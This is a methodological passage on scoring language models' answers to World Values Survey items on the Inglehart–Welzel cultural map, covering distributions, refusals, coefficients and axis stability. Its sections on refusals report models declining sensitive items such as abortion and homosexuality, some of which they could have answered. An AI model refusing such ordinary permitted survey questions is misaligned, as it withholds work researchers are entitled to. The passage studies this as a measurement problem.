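The main evidence for this method comes from *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024). The study asked models to match the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or the people of a given country. It compared distributions obtained by having the model state percentages, having it write a sequence of 30 simulated answers in one reply, and reading the probabilities of the answer tokens, which repeated sampling at temperature 1 would converge to. It measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute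 differences between the model's shares and the real ones, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities after adjusting the temperature | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |

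The unadjusted token probabilities were too concentrated on one or two answers and did worse than giving every option the same share, which has an error of 0.363. Adjusting the temperature removed much of the error for the two OpenAI models but little for Llama. The comparison puts the sequences at a slight disadvantage, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115.

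Meister and colleagues showed the same problem with a biased coin, where the correct distribution is known. They told a model how often the coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability it assigned to "H" was often far from the figure in the prompt. The model came much closer when it generated a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) and *Accurate in space* also use stated distributions. Both rely on Meister and colleagues' comparison, so they aren't independent evidence for the method. That comparison covers older models and a broad set of questions, including interest in books. Nobody appears to have repeated it for the ten map items.

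It also concerns how well a model can describe a human group, and stated percentages are better for that purpose. If the question is what the model itself tends to answer, a poor match with people doesn't make the token probabilities wrong. They determine the replies that users get at temperature 1, so percentages stated for a population can't replace them.

### Three designs

The table compares the repeated part of each design.

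| | Tao and colleagues | Nguyen and Ahmad's repeated runs | *Accurate in space* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies per item | 10, one for each descriptor | 10 to one prompt | 10 to one prompt |
| Content of a reply | One answer | One answer | A percentage for every answer |
| What the average estimates | The favourite answer, across wordings | The mean answer to one wording | The mean the model expects in a population |
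| What causes the spread | Wording | Random picks | Changes in the stated percentages |

Averaging over Tao and colleagues' ten descriptors can reduce the main weakness of temperature 0. If a model is nearly undecided about trust, some descriptors may lead it to answer 1 and others 2, so the average falls in between. This works only if the descriptors move the answer in both directions, and they may not, since Qwen2.5-3B gave identical ratings under thirty prompts.

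Of the three, Nguyen and Ahmad's repeated runs come closest to isolating random variation, since the prompt stays fixed and the small open models run at temperature 1. When they plotted a point for each run, most models' ten points lay close together compared with the distances between models, though a few models' points were widely spread. They used these runs only to estimate noise. The positions they report come from separate runs with varied descriptors, so their study doesn't show how far each model's point would move if it were computed from sampled means.

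Models give much less extreme answers when asked for a distribution than when asked for a single rating. The distributions from the four models in *Accurate in space* averaged 4.32 for homosexuality, not far above the human mean of 3.58, whereas GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B consistently gave 10 when Nguyen and Ahmad asked for one person's rating. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the method, because the models were different and most of the percentage prompts named a country.

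A better comparison uses only the prompts that named no country. For three of the four models, the position from these prompts was closest to the model's own estimate for Uruguay or Argentina. For Qwen3.6-Plus, it was closest to the estimate for Taiwan. GPT-4o's single answers had put it near Finland and the Netherlands. The study of percentages didn't include Finland among its 40 countries, but it did include the Netherlands, which wasn't among the five closest countries for any model. A model can evidently describe a world that is less secular and tolerant than its own single answers.

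### Why samples aren't respondents

A hundred replies from a model all come from one set of probabilities, so the share of each answer can't be read as a share of a population, as it could in a survey of a hundred people. If the model rates homosexuality at 10 in 60 of the replies, it gives that answer about 60 percent of the time. That doesn't show how many people would give the same answer.

In the example at the start, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increases the standard deviation of the answers from 0 to 1.87. The researcher can therefore change how much the answers disagree without changing what the model has learned about people. No such setting controls disagreement within a human population. Among survey respondents, the standard deviation on this item is 3.21.

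The percentages in a stated distribution are a claim about how much people disagree, which the researcher can check against a survey. The variation between ten repeated replies only measures how consistently the model makes that claim. If all ten replies describe a society as evenly split over abortion, there is no variation between them, even though each describes a great deal of disagreement.

Sampling a model more times also doesn't make its replies a sample of a population. With 1,000 replies at temperature 1, the standard error of the mean in the F118 example would be 0.05 points, but this measures only the precision of one model's average answer to one prompt. A different descriptor could still move the average by a whole point.

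## Handling refusals and missing answers

Each coordinate on the map is a weighted sum of ten z-scores, so a model needs an answer to every item. If it refuses one, the researcher has to leave the model out, get an answer some other way or change the sum. Even when only one answer is missing, that choice can move the model's point by more than one map unit.

### Refusals, format errors and off-scale answers

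A refusal contains no answer. A format error contains a valid answer in the wrong form, such as a full sentence where the prompt asked for a number. An off-scale answer has the right form but a value the item doesn't allow, such as 0 on a scale from 1 to 10.

A script can compare each whole reply with the list of permitted answers and set aside the rest for a person to read. It shouldn't search a long reply for the first number, because "I can't rate this on a scale from 1 to 10" would become a 1, which means "never justifiable" on the homosexuality item. Tao and colleagues checked every reply by hand, extracted the answer from wordy ones and recorded a null value for refusals. Nguyen and Ahmad count refusals and unreadable answers together, so their figures may overstate how often models refuse.

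When a model gives an off-scale answer, it is best to ask the question again. Changing a 0 to 1, the nearest permitted value, assumes that the model meant the lowest rating. When a model states a distribution, the equivalent problem is probabilities that don't add up to 1. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* rescaled probabilities when their total was slightly too high, using the same rule for all four models, and discarded malformed replies.

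An empty reply can be mistaken for a refusal, but it may mean that a model reasoning in writing reached its length limit before it answered. A 5 on the homosexuality question passes every check, although the model may have chosen it to avoid taking a position.

### How often models refuse the ten items

Tao and colleagues recorded refusals from only one of their five models, GPT-3.5-turbo, and only when the prompt named a country. With 107 countries and ten descriptors, each item had 1,070 prompts. The model refused the abortion item (F120) in 30 of them and the homosexuality item (F118) in 2. But they also say they removed Libya because the model refused F118 under all ten descriptors, which would be at least ten refusals. They may have swapped the counts for the two items.

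Refusals were far more common among the small open models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested. The table shows how many replies were unusable when they used thirty prompts per item.

| Item | Llama 3.1-8B | AceGPT-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | Other eight models (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (A008) | 0 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust (A165) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority (E018) | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
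| Petitions (E025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| God (F063) | 1 | 26 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Homosexuality (F118) | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Abortion (F120) | 30 | 21 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| National pride (G006) | 0 | 30 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Post-materialist index (Y002) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Autonomy index (Y003) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under every prompt, Llama 3.1-8B, from Meta, refused both items on what is justifiable but answered nearly everything else. AceGPT-7B never gave a usable answer on national pride, and it also failed on most prompts about God, happiness and abortion.

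Nguyen and Ahmad expect refusals to become more common as developers train models to be more cautious. Their own results don't clearly support this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model they tested, gave a usable answer to all 300 prompts. *Accurate in space* obtained ten usable replies to every question from each of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but the researchers repeated failed requests and don't report how often. They also asked the models to estimate a population's answers, which a cautious model may refuse less often than a request for its own rating. No published study seems to report how often the newest models refuse the ten items when asked them directly.

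### Why refusals aren't random gaps

The answers models gave may be a poor guide to the ones they didn't, because the unusable replies are not spread randomly across items. The questions on abortion, homosexuality, God and national pride account for 202 of the 267 unusable replies in the table, or 76 percent, but only 40 percent of the prompts. Without Llama and AceGPT, the share of unusable replies is 77 percent.

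Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this to safety training, which discourages models from giving opinions on contested topics. Societies also differ most on these topics, so the gaps remove much of the information the map depends on. The explanation fits Llama better than AceGPT, because happiness is hardly a contested topic and some of AceGPT's unusable replies may simply have been unreadable.

Other surveys show a similar concentration. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined 29 sensitive survey questions and found a refusal rate of 42 percent on LGBTQ+ topics, compared with 22 percent on gender equality. When models did answer the LGBTQ+ questions, they were reasonably accurate, so they apparently refused questions they could have answered. Nearly every instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) refused the questions with ten-point scales, including the one on homosexuality. In Nguyen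 and Ahmad's tests, by contrast, ten of the twelve models gave usable answers on homosexuality under at least 25 of the 30 prompts. Differences in prompts or models could explain the gap, so the refusal rate in one study is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

Refusals also depend on the persona the model is asked to adopt. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), several models answered a survey about abortion as 627 invented personas. Only Llama 3.1-8B refused outright, for 8.3 to 10.2 percent of the personas in each of three runs. It refused at least once for 75 percent of personas whose race was "Other", but for only 8.1 percent of white personas. Discarding the refusals would therefore have raised the share of white personas in the sample.

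A researcher can't safely infer from the wording of these refusals which end of the scale the missing answers belong to. One refusal read "I cannot create content that promotes or condones abortion", which sounds like disapproval. Another was an objection to answer options that stigmatise people who have had abortions, which sounds like the opposite.

People skip sensitive questions too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used 47 questions from the European Social Survey. Respondents most often left unanswered the questions about their position on the left–right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. For each of these two, at least one model refused every time. An item missing from a model's answers may therefore also have the weakest human data.

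### Leaving out the model or the run

Nguyen and Ahmad left Llama and AceGPT off their map. This avoids inventing data, but it means their finding that every model falls on the self-expression side covers only the ten models they could place. AceGPT was the only model in the study aimed at Arabic speakers, so leaving it out removed the most direct test of whether training a model for Arabic speakers moves it towards Arab countries on the map.

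Discarding incomplete runs, each a set of ten answers, is less drastic. Tao and colleagues dropped any set with a null value and averaged the rest. This affected about 3 percent of sets and made little difference to most countries. But Libya lost all ten of its sets, so GPT-3.5-turbo's average distance after cultural prompting omits it. Libya was likely to be a difficult country, since without cultural prompting it was the second farthest from the model's position, at 5.04 map units.

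The method fails when refusals are frequent. When Nguyen and Ahmad ran one prompt ten times at temperature 1, AceGPT gave between three and ten usable answers per item. If its failures were independent across items, about 1 set of answers in 120 would be complete. Llama would have no complete sets, because it refused the abortion item all ten times.

### Filling in the human mean

A researcher can keep the model on the map by replacing the missing answer with the human mean. The horizontal coordinate is

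x = 1.81 × (c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c₁₀z₁₀) + 0.38,

where cᵢ is the scoring coefficient of item i and zᵢ = (rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ is the z-score of the model's answer rᵢ. Setting the answer to item k equal to the mean μₖ gives

cₖzₖ = cₖ × (μₖ − μₖ) / σₖ = 0.

The item then contributes nothing to the position. On the horizontal axis, the filled point differs by −1.81cₖzₖ from the point the model's real answer would have produced. The vertical error has the same form, with 1.61 in place of 1.81.

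Filling in the mean causes the largest error when the missing answers would have been extreme, because it makes a very tolerant or very disapproving model look closer to the middle. Suppose Llama would have rated both homosexuality and abortion at 10, and each item has a coefficient of 0.35 on its own axis and 0 on the other. The z-scores would be 2.00 and 2.41. Filling in the means would move the point 1.27 map units towards survival values and 1.36 towards traditional values, or 1.86 in total. If Llama would have answered 1 to both, the point would move 0.51 towards self-expression values and 0.45 towards secular-rational values.

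Removing an answer doesn't always move a model's point towards the centre of the map. If the model's other answers place it on the survival side, removing a tolerant answer on homosexuality moves it farther from the centre.

As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with a z-score of zero. This placed the model at about (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any in the Middle East or North Africa. They warn that this position is not validated and that filling in an answer makes the results look more stable than they are, because the filled value never varies between runs. A z-score of zero is the mean among human respondents, which is 1.55 for national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad describe it as the midpoint of the four-point scale, which is 2.5.

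Nguyen and Ahmad nonetheless treat the result as a sign that training on Arabic text did not move AceGPT towards Arab values. This is weak evidence, because AceGPT gave usable answers about God to only 4 of the 30 prompts and about happiness to only 6, so far more was missing than its answers about national pride.

When the prompt names a country, filling in that country's mean for a missing answer would be worse, because it credits the model with the correct answer and makes the model look better aligned than it is.

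The researcher can also avoid guessing a missing answer by using the formula to compute the point once with the lowest possible answer and once with the highest, then reporting the range. For Llama, with the same coefficients, the range is about 1.8 map units on each axis. This is too wide to identify the nearest country, but may be narrow enough to rule out distant ones.

### Asking again

Repeating a failed request, as *Accurate in space* did, works well for format errors and occasional refusals, but at temperature 0 the same prompt will normally produce the same refusal.

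At temperature 1, Llama answered the homosexuality item in three of ten runs, and AceGPT answered the national pride item in five. At Llama's rate, ten usable answers would take about 33 requests. The mean of those answers would describe only the minority of replies in which the model answered. Researchers should report the number of attempts beside the mean so that readers can distinguish a model that refuses 70 percent of the time from one that always answers.

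### Rewording the question

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to avoid AceGPT's refusals on the God item, the item's median noise-to-signal ratio rose from 0.95 to 1.45, the highest of the ten items, and the worst single ratio reached 7.31. After they restored the original wording, abortion became the least reliable item.

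They conclude that the rewording had hidden AceGPT's refusals inside noisy answers, but this can't fully explain the change in the median ratio. AceGPT's ratio is above the median even with the survey's wording, so raising it would leave the median unchanged. The new question must also have made other models less consistent or reduced the spread between models, which is the denominator of every ratio. Reworded questions also have no human answers to compare with, because survey respondents were never asked them.

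Changing the descriptor is safer if the model refuses because of the role, not the question. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to complete a questionnaire as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, but answered all eighteen items under three other identities. Reading the refusals shows which part of the prompt to change. The new descriptor should apply to every item and model, because using it only where a model refused would mix two tasks.

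### Dropping the item for models and countries

A researcher can also drop the refused item for both the model and the country, which avoids the false gap that can arise from filling in the human mean for the model alone. For example, a country's average rating for homosexuality might be 8, which has a z-score of 1.38. A model whose missing answer was set to the human mean would then appear 0.87 map units from that country on this item, even if it would also have answered 8.

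*Accurate in space* applies this rule to gaps in the human data. It treats the four child qualities separately, which gives thirteen components, and keeps a component for a country only if, in every wave used, more than half the respondents gave a valid answer. It then scores the model's answers for that country on the same components. Keeping the components constant prevents a country from appearing to move merely because one wave omitted a question.

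Nine of the 40 countries were missing at least one component. Iraq had only eight, and Egypt lacked the items on God, abortion and homosexuality. The homosexuality item was missing for five countries in all. Excluding all nine countries changed the models' average distances from the surveyed positions by no more than 0.005, on a map where the average country is 0.40 from the centre. The incomplete countries therefore had little effect on the overall accuracy results, but this check doesn't measure how far dropping an item moves any one country or model.

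Dropping every item that any model refused leaves fewer items as more models are added. Including Llama means dropping homosexuality and abortion for everyone, and including AceGPT means dropping national pride as well. Only three items would remain on the vertical axis and four on the horizontal one. The researcher can instead keep the full map for models that answered everything and draw a second, reduced map that includes the others. Placing the models that answered everything on both maps shows how much the missing items matter. If their nearest countries change when those items are dropped, Llama's nearest countries on the reduced map are also unreliable.

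## Computing the model's coordinates

With the ten answers coded, a few steps of arithmetic produce the model point. The researcher first turns each code rᵢ into a z-score, using the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the human answers to that item:

zᵢ = (rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Each item has one scoring coefficient for the horizontal axis, cᵢ, and another for the vertical axis, dᵢ. The researcher multiplies the z-scores by these coefficients and adds the products for each axis:

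f₁ = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c₁₀z₁₀

f₂ = d₁z₁ + d₂z₂ + … + d₁₀z₁₀.

The rescaling constants then convert the two scores to map units:

x = 1.81 × f₁ + 0.38

y = 1.61 × f₂ − 0.01.

Only the ten codes come from the model. The other 44 numbers (ten means, ten standard deviations, twenty coefficients and four constants) come from the human data and the published map.

### Deriving the coefficients from the loadings

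Tao and colleagues write that they computed the models' scores by "applying the loadings" to the standardised answers. Taken literally, this would give the wrong result, because loadings are correlations between items and axes, not the weights needed to compute scores.

The weights follow from the loadings by least squares. Write the rotated loadings as a table L with ten rows and two columns, and a respondent's ten z-scores as a column z. The two axes approximate those z-scores by Lf, where f holds the respondent's two scores. For a language model, z is known and f is not, so the researcher looks for the f that makes the squared differences between z and Lf as small as possible. That f satisfies

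Lᵀ(z − Lf) = 0,

which gives

f = (LᵀL)⁻¹Lᵀz.

The scoring coefficients are therefore the two columns of

W = L(LᵀL)⁻¹.

For principal components with a varimax rotation, these coefficients exactly reproduce the standardised scores that statistics software saves for the human respondents, so people and models are scored the same way. To check the coefficients, the researcher can compute LᵀW, which should be the two-by-two identity matrix. The researcher can also run a few survey respondents with complete answers through the script written for the model, and their scores should match the ones the software saved.

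Two items with a correlation of 0.6 show the difference between a loading and a coefficient. Their first component has a variance of 1.6, and each item loads 0.89 on it. With one axis, W reduces to each loading divided by the sum of the squared loadings, or 0.89 / 1.6 = 0.56. Someone with a z-score of 1 on both items has a component score of 1.12. Using the loadings as weights gives 1.79, which is too high by a factor of 1.6. In general, this mistake multiplies the correct scores by LᵀL, which stretches the two axes by different amounts and also mixes them if some items load on both.

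Using raw loadings as weights for the models alone is a serious error when country positions come from the software's saved scores, because every model then appears more extreme than it is. Tao and colleagues probably avoided this, since several of their models landed within 0.3 map units of a country. Their description may use "loadings" to mean the eigenvectors, as some programs do. Eigenvectors do work as weights once the researcher has divided each by the square root of its eigenvalue and applied the rotation.

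### From ten answers to a point

The hypothetical model from the section on recoding answered that it is quite happy, that most people can be trusted and that it has signed a petition. It rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10. The next table shows how to compute its coordinates from all ten answers.

The means and standard deviations for nine items come from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, which computed them from individual responses to WVS waves 4 to 7. That study has no figures for the autonomy index as a whole, so the table uses the unweighted counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey 2010-2014, Wave 6* (2021) for that item. The 89,537 valid scores have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 1.15, so a score of +2 becomes (2 − 0.08) / 1.15 = 1.67.

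Tao and colleagues don't report their loadings, so the table assumes the individual-level loadings from Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 book, with signs that match the survey codes. It also assumes that each item loads on only one axis. The squared loadings sum to 1.52 for the horizontal axis and 1.85 for the vertical axis, and each coefficient is the item's loading divided by the sum for its axis.

| Item | Code | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score | Loading (assumed) | Coefficient | Contribution |
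|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizontal axis** | | | | | | | |
| Happiness (A008) | 2 | 1.89 | 0.727 | 0.15 | −0.59 | −0.389 | −0.06 |
| Trust (A165) | 1 | 1.72 | 0.447 | −1.61 | −0.44 | −0.290 | 0.47 |
| Petitions (E025) | 1 | 2.20 | 0.814 | −1.47 | −0.54 | −0.356 | 0.52 |
| Homosexuality (F118) | 10 | 3.58 | 3.21 | 2.00 | 0.58 | 0.382 | 0.76 |
| Post-materialist index (Y002) | 3 | 1.78 | 0.623 | 1.96 | 0.59 | 0.389 | 0.76 |
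| Score f₁ | | | | | | | 2.46 |
| **Vertical axis** | | | | | | | |
| Authority (E018) | 2 | 1.55 | 0.731 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.275 | 0.17 |
| God (F063) | 5 | 7.67 | 3.06 | −0.87 | −0.70 | −0.378 | 0.33 |
| Abortion (F120) | 8 | 3.23 | 2.81 | 1.70 | 0.61 | 0.329 | 0.56 |
| National pride (G006) | 2 | 1.55 | 0.735 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.324 | 0.20 |
| Autonomy index (Y003) | +2 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 1.67 | 0.61 | 0.329 | 0.55 |
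| Score f₂ | | | | | | | 1.80 |

The totals use unrounded figures. Rescaling gives

x = 1.81 × 2.46 + 0.38 = 4.83

y = 1.61 × 1.80 − 0.01 = 2.90.

The trusting answer has a code below the mean, so its z-score is negative. Its coefficient is also negative, so the product is positive and the answer moves the model to the right. Using the loadings as coefficients would have put the point at (7.13, 5.38).

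The assumption that each item loads on only one axis isn't quite right. The ten assumed loadings account for 33.7 percent of the variance in the items, but the two axes in the book's individual-level fit explain 39 percent. The other 5.3 points must come from items' loadings on the other axis, which would average about 0.23 in size. The abortion and homosexuality items might have some of these loadings, since they are assigned to different axes but people who accept one tend to accept the other.

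Suppose that homosexuality also has a loading of 0.3 on the vertical axis and abortion a loading of 0.3 on the horizontal one. LᵀL then has nonzero off-diagonal entries, and the full formula for W puts the model at (4.51, 2.58). That is 0.45 map units from the first result, more than twice GPT-4o's distance from Finland. Loadings copied from a book can therefore show how the calculation works, but identifying the nearest country requires the complete table of loadings from a new fit.

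The means and standard deviations also have to come from that fit. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), which reproduces Tao and colleagues' map, uses the survey weights to compute the means and standard deviations, and again to average respondents within each country and wave. A researcher who standardised the human answers with weighted means has to standardise the model's answers with the same means.

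### Points beyond the human range

The imagined model is farther to the right than any country is likely to be. De Benedictis and colleagues list the highest and lowest national average on each item among 54 countries in the sixth WVS wave. An imaginary country with the most self-expressive average on all five horizontal items would take happiness from Mexico, trust from the Netherlands, petitions from New Zealand, and homosexuality and post-materialism from Sweden. (Mexico's average of 1.39 is the happiest because the survey gives happier answers lower numbers, although De Benedictis and colleagues describe it as the lowest happiness.) With the coefficients in the table, this country's horizontal coordinate is 3.71, compared with 4.83 for the model.

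Sweden's average of 8.47 on the homosexuality question includes Swedes who answered 1. A model that always answers 10 has no low answers to bring its average down, so it can land far outside the area that countries occupy, as an individual Swede can.

Under the same assumptions, an individual's most extreme answers to the ten questions limit the horizontal coordinate to between −4.06 and 5.80 and the vertical one to between −2.57 and 6.09. Loadings on the other axis would change these limits somewhat. A researcher can compute the limits from the actual coefficients before plotting any models. A model point outside them can't come from ten valid answers, so the calculation must contain a mistake, but a point beyond the countries and still within the limits may be correct.

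Greco and colleagues mark the human range on their map of fictional people with a rectangle around the real countries. The rectangle makes extreme points easy to spot, but it includes corners with no countries, so a point inside it can still represent an unusual combination of values.

Averaging a model's answers over different simulated respondents brings its coordinates closer to the range of countries. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained models on survey answers from eight countries and placed each model's combined answers on the map. Their prompts gave the respondent an age, sex, marital status, education and social class. If a model's answers vary with these details, its average on the trust item can be 1.4, as a country's can, instead of 1 or 2. The averages must still be standardised with the individual-level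 standard deviations. *Accurate in space* notes that standardising people's answers and then averaging them gives the same result as standardising the average, but this is true only if both calculations use the same standard deviation.

### Country-level loadings

The published country-level loadings, which are higher than the individual-level ones and easier to find, belong with the standard deviations of national averages. These are smaller than the standard deviations of individual answers because national averages leave out the differences within countries, so the same answer gets a larger z-score.

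On the trust item, national averages in De Benedictis and colleagues' data run from 1.33 to 1.97. If they follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the range across 54 countries covers about 4.5 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.14, compared with 0.447 among individuals. An answer of 1 then has a z-score of about −5.3 using the country standard deviation, instead of −1.6 using the individual one. The exact score depends on the shape of the distribution, but it can't be closer to zero than −2.3, because a standard deviation can't exceed half the range.

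The next table shows the imagined model's coordinates under several combinations. The last row uses the same rough method to estimate the country-level standard deviations for all ten items. Both country-level rows use loadings from the 78 societies in the 2005 book, again with each item on one axis only.

| Weights | Standard deviations | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients from individual-level loadings | Individuals | 4.83 | 2.90 |
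| Individual-level loadings used as coefficients | Individuals | 7.13 | 5.38 |
| Coefficients from country-level loadings | Individuals | 3.62 | 2.13 |
| Coefficients from country-level loadings | National averages (estimated) | 8.7 | 4.9 |

The mistake in the third row is the most dangerous because its result looks plausible. Country-level loadings are larger than individual-level ones, so dividing by the sum of their squares gives smaller coefficients. Applying these coefficients to individual z-scores moves every model towards the middle of the map, where it may land close to a real country.

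The last row uses loadings and standard deviations from the same level, so the only mistake is applying the published constants. The countries would spread out as well, so the model's place among them would be less distorted than its coordinates are. Its place would still change somewhat, because a country-level fit changes how much each item contributes to the score. Switching to country-level standard deviations roughly doubles the z-scores on homosexuality but nearly triples those on the post-materialist index, where countries' averages are close together. The post-materialist index contributes 31 percent of the imagined model's horizontal score in the individual-level calculation and about 40 percent in the country-level one.

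### Nguyen and Ahmad's map

Nguyen and Ahmad used a country-level fit of this kind, with the published constants. They don't mention a rotation or print the loadings.

Some of the resulting positions are extreme. GPT-4o-mini is at (6.05, −1.72), which would be by a wide margin the most self-expressive position of any model in the study. Qwen2.5-3B is at (1.81, 3.96), and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B is at (2.72, 3.77). Nguyen and Ahmad don't explain why these values are so extreme.

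The units are a likely reason, although this is an inference. GPT-4o-mini's horizontal coordinate of 6.05 is slightly above the rough individual-level maximum of 5.80, but it is not especially surprising in a country-level fit. If the component scores had a standard deviation of 1 across countries, the model was 3.1 standard deviations from the average country. Whole-number answers can easily produce such a distance. GPT-4o-mini always rated homosexuality at 10, about four country-level standard deviations above the mean by the rough estimate above.

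A missing rotation could be another reason, particularly for the vertical coordinates. The University of Denver's page describes the country-level indices as factor scores after a varimax rotation. De Benedictis and colleagues' unrotated fit put unhappy and materialist societies at the top of its second component. If Nguyen and Ahmad's second component is similar, Qwen2.5-3B's score of 3.96 could mean that the model gave unhappy or materialist answers, and wouldn't show that it is unusually secular. Nguyen and Ahmad's loadings would show whether the two components are similar.

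These doubts also affect the study's main comparison with earlier work. Nguyen and Ahmad place GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and describe this as close to the (3.35, 0.50) they attribute to Tao and colleagues. They call that reference point the average position of the GPT models in one place and the position of GPT-4o in another. Either way, Tao and colleagues' coordinates come from an individual-level fit, so similar numbers on the two maps don't represent similar positions. The finding that all ten models are on the self-expression side is safer because it depends much less on the units, but it still depends on the horizontal component measuring self-expression.

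A researcher who wants a country-level map can easily avoid this problem by keeping the scores in between-country standard deviations and leaving out the published constants. To convert the scores to published units, they can regress the published country coordinates on the new ones and apply the resulting slope and intercept to the models' scores.

### Equal weights

*Accurate in space* avoids loadings altogether. It gives each z-score a positive sign if a high code favours the secular-rational or self-expression end and a negative sign otherwise, then averages the z-scores on each axis. For the imagined model, the horizontal score is

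(−0.15 + 1.61 + 1.47 + 2.00 + 1.96) / 5 = 1.38.

The vertical axis has eight components, counting each of the four child qualities, and their average is 0.97.

Countries' scores fall within about ±0.70 on each axis, so the model is again well outside the human range, roughly twice as far out horizontally as the most extreme countries. These scores aren't in map units. With the coefficients from the worked example, one unit of the equal-weight horizontal score corresponds to about 3.3 map units, so a distance of 0.2 in *Accurate in space* is much larger than a distance of 0.2 in Tao and colleagues' results.

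Equal weights have two practical advantages. Anyone can reproduce the scores from a table of means, standard deviations and signs, without the survey file or a decision about rotation, and when an item is missing, the rest can be averaged. These are more convincing reasons than the one the study gives, which is that the same rule can apply to survey respondents and models, so any gap between them reflects their answers and not the scoring. That is a good reason to use one fixed rule, but a fixed set of scoring coefficients would also treat both sides alike.

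Equal weighting makes little difference on the horizontal axis, where the assumed coefficients range only from 0.29 to 0.39 in size. Converting the equal-weight score of 1.38 to map units gives about 4.9, compared with 4.83 from the full calculation. Equal weighting matters more on the vertical axis, because four of the eight components are child qualities. Together these supply half the score, whereas the autonomy index supplies about a fifth of the total weight in the ten-item version. Unusual views on raising children would therefore shift a model's position much more on this map than on Tao and colleagues'.

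Equal weighting also lets the two axes correlate. If rich countries score high on both, the country points stretch along the diagonal, and a model near that diagonal may be less unusual than one equally far from the centre in another direction. The varimax solution removes this correlation among individual respondents, but it can remain among national averages.

### Refitting the axes with models included

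Another option is to add the models' answers to the human data and fit the axes again. This could change the axes, because models can be extreme in the same direction on many items. Adding people from more countries, who bring ordinary human variation, needn't have that effect. Inglehart and Welzel report that the same two dimensions appeared when researchers repeated the 1990–1991 analysis with data from 1995–1998, even though the new data included 23 additional countries.

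The harm from including models in the fit depends on the size of the dataset. Adding twelve models to Tao and colleagues' 393,536 survey responses would change almost nothing, so there would be no reason to include them. Adding ten models to 88 national averages can change the fit substantially. Suppose two items are uncorrelated across the countries. Adding ten models that all score 4 standard deviations above the country mean on both items raises the correlation from 0 to 0.62. The first axis would then largely describe the difference between models and people, and the countries would cluster at one end.

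A further step is to fit the axes to models alone. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with a moral-values questionnaire that doesn't include the ten map items. The models clustered by company on the resulting chart, and OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5-turbo were to the left of all the others. Typical human answers were far from most of the newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Such a chart shows how models differ from one another, but its axes depend on which models the researcher included. Adding another company's models could change what the axes mean, and the axes need not correspond to traditional or survival values.

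### Keeping the axes fixed over time

Comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model requires the same axes for both. If a researcher refits the axes between the two comparisons, a model's point can move even though its answers haven't changed. For example, if a new survey wave raises the human mean on the homosexuality question from 3.58 to 4.00, the z-score of a model that still answers 10 falls from 2.00 to 1.87, and its point moves 0.09 map units to the left.

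A change in the rotation can have a larger effect. If the new fit turns the axes by five degrees, the imagined model's point moves by about 0.45 map units. Points near the centre hardly move, but models tend to be far from it, so small changes in the fit affect them more.

*Accurate in space* computes its means and standard deviations once, from all respondents together, and uses them for every wave. Recomputing the country coordinates from the published figures reproduced the saved ones exactly. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps its axes fixed. It fits them to individual respondents and uses the same axes for every occupation it gives the model, so any difference in position between a nurse and an engineer comes from the answers.

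The scale goes out of date because its fixed centre describes the average respondent of the years in the fit. Researchers can fit new axes when data from the eighth WVS wave arrive. If they have kept the coded answers of every earlier model, they can recompute those models' coordinates with the new set of 44 numbers and compare old and new models on one map. Published coordinates aren't enough, because many different sets of ten answers produce the same point.

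## Estimating the error and the weight of each choice

If a model changes one answer by one step, its point moves by a fixed amount. On the horizontal axis the shift is

1.81 × cᵢ / σᵢ,

where cᵢ and σᵢ are, as before, the item's scoring coefficient and human standard deviation. On the vertical axis it is 1.61 × dᵢ / σᵢ. The other nine answers don't affect the shift, because each coordinate is a weighted sum. A researcher can therefore work out before sending any prompts which answers could move the point most.

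### One step on each item

The table shows how far a position on the map shifts, in map units, when an item's code rises by one. It uses the human standard deviations and assumed coefficients from the worked example with the imagined model.

| Item | Codes | Shift on x | Shift on y | Whole scale, main axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (A165) | 1 to 2 | −1.17 | ±0.39 | 1.17 |
| Post-materialist index (Y002) | 1 to 3 | +1.13 | ±0.28 | 2.26 |
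| Happiness (A008) | 1 to 4 | −0.97 | ±0.24 | 2.90 |
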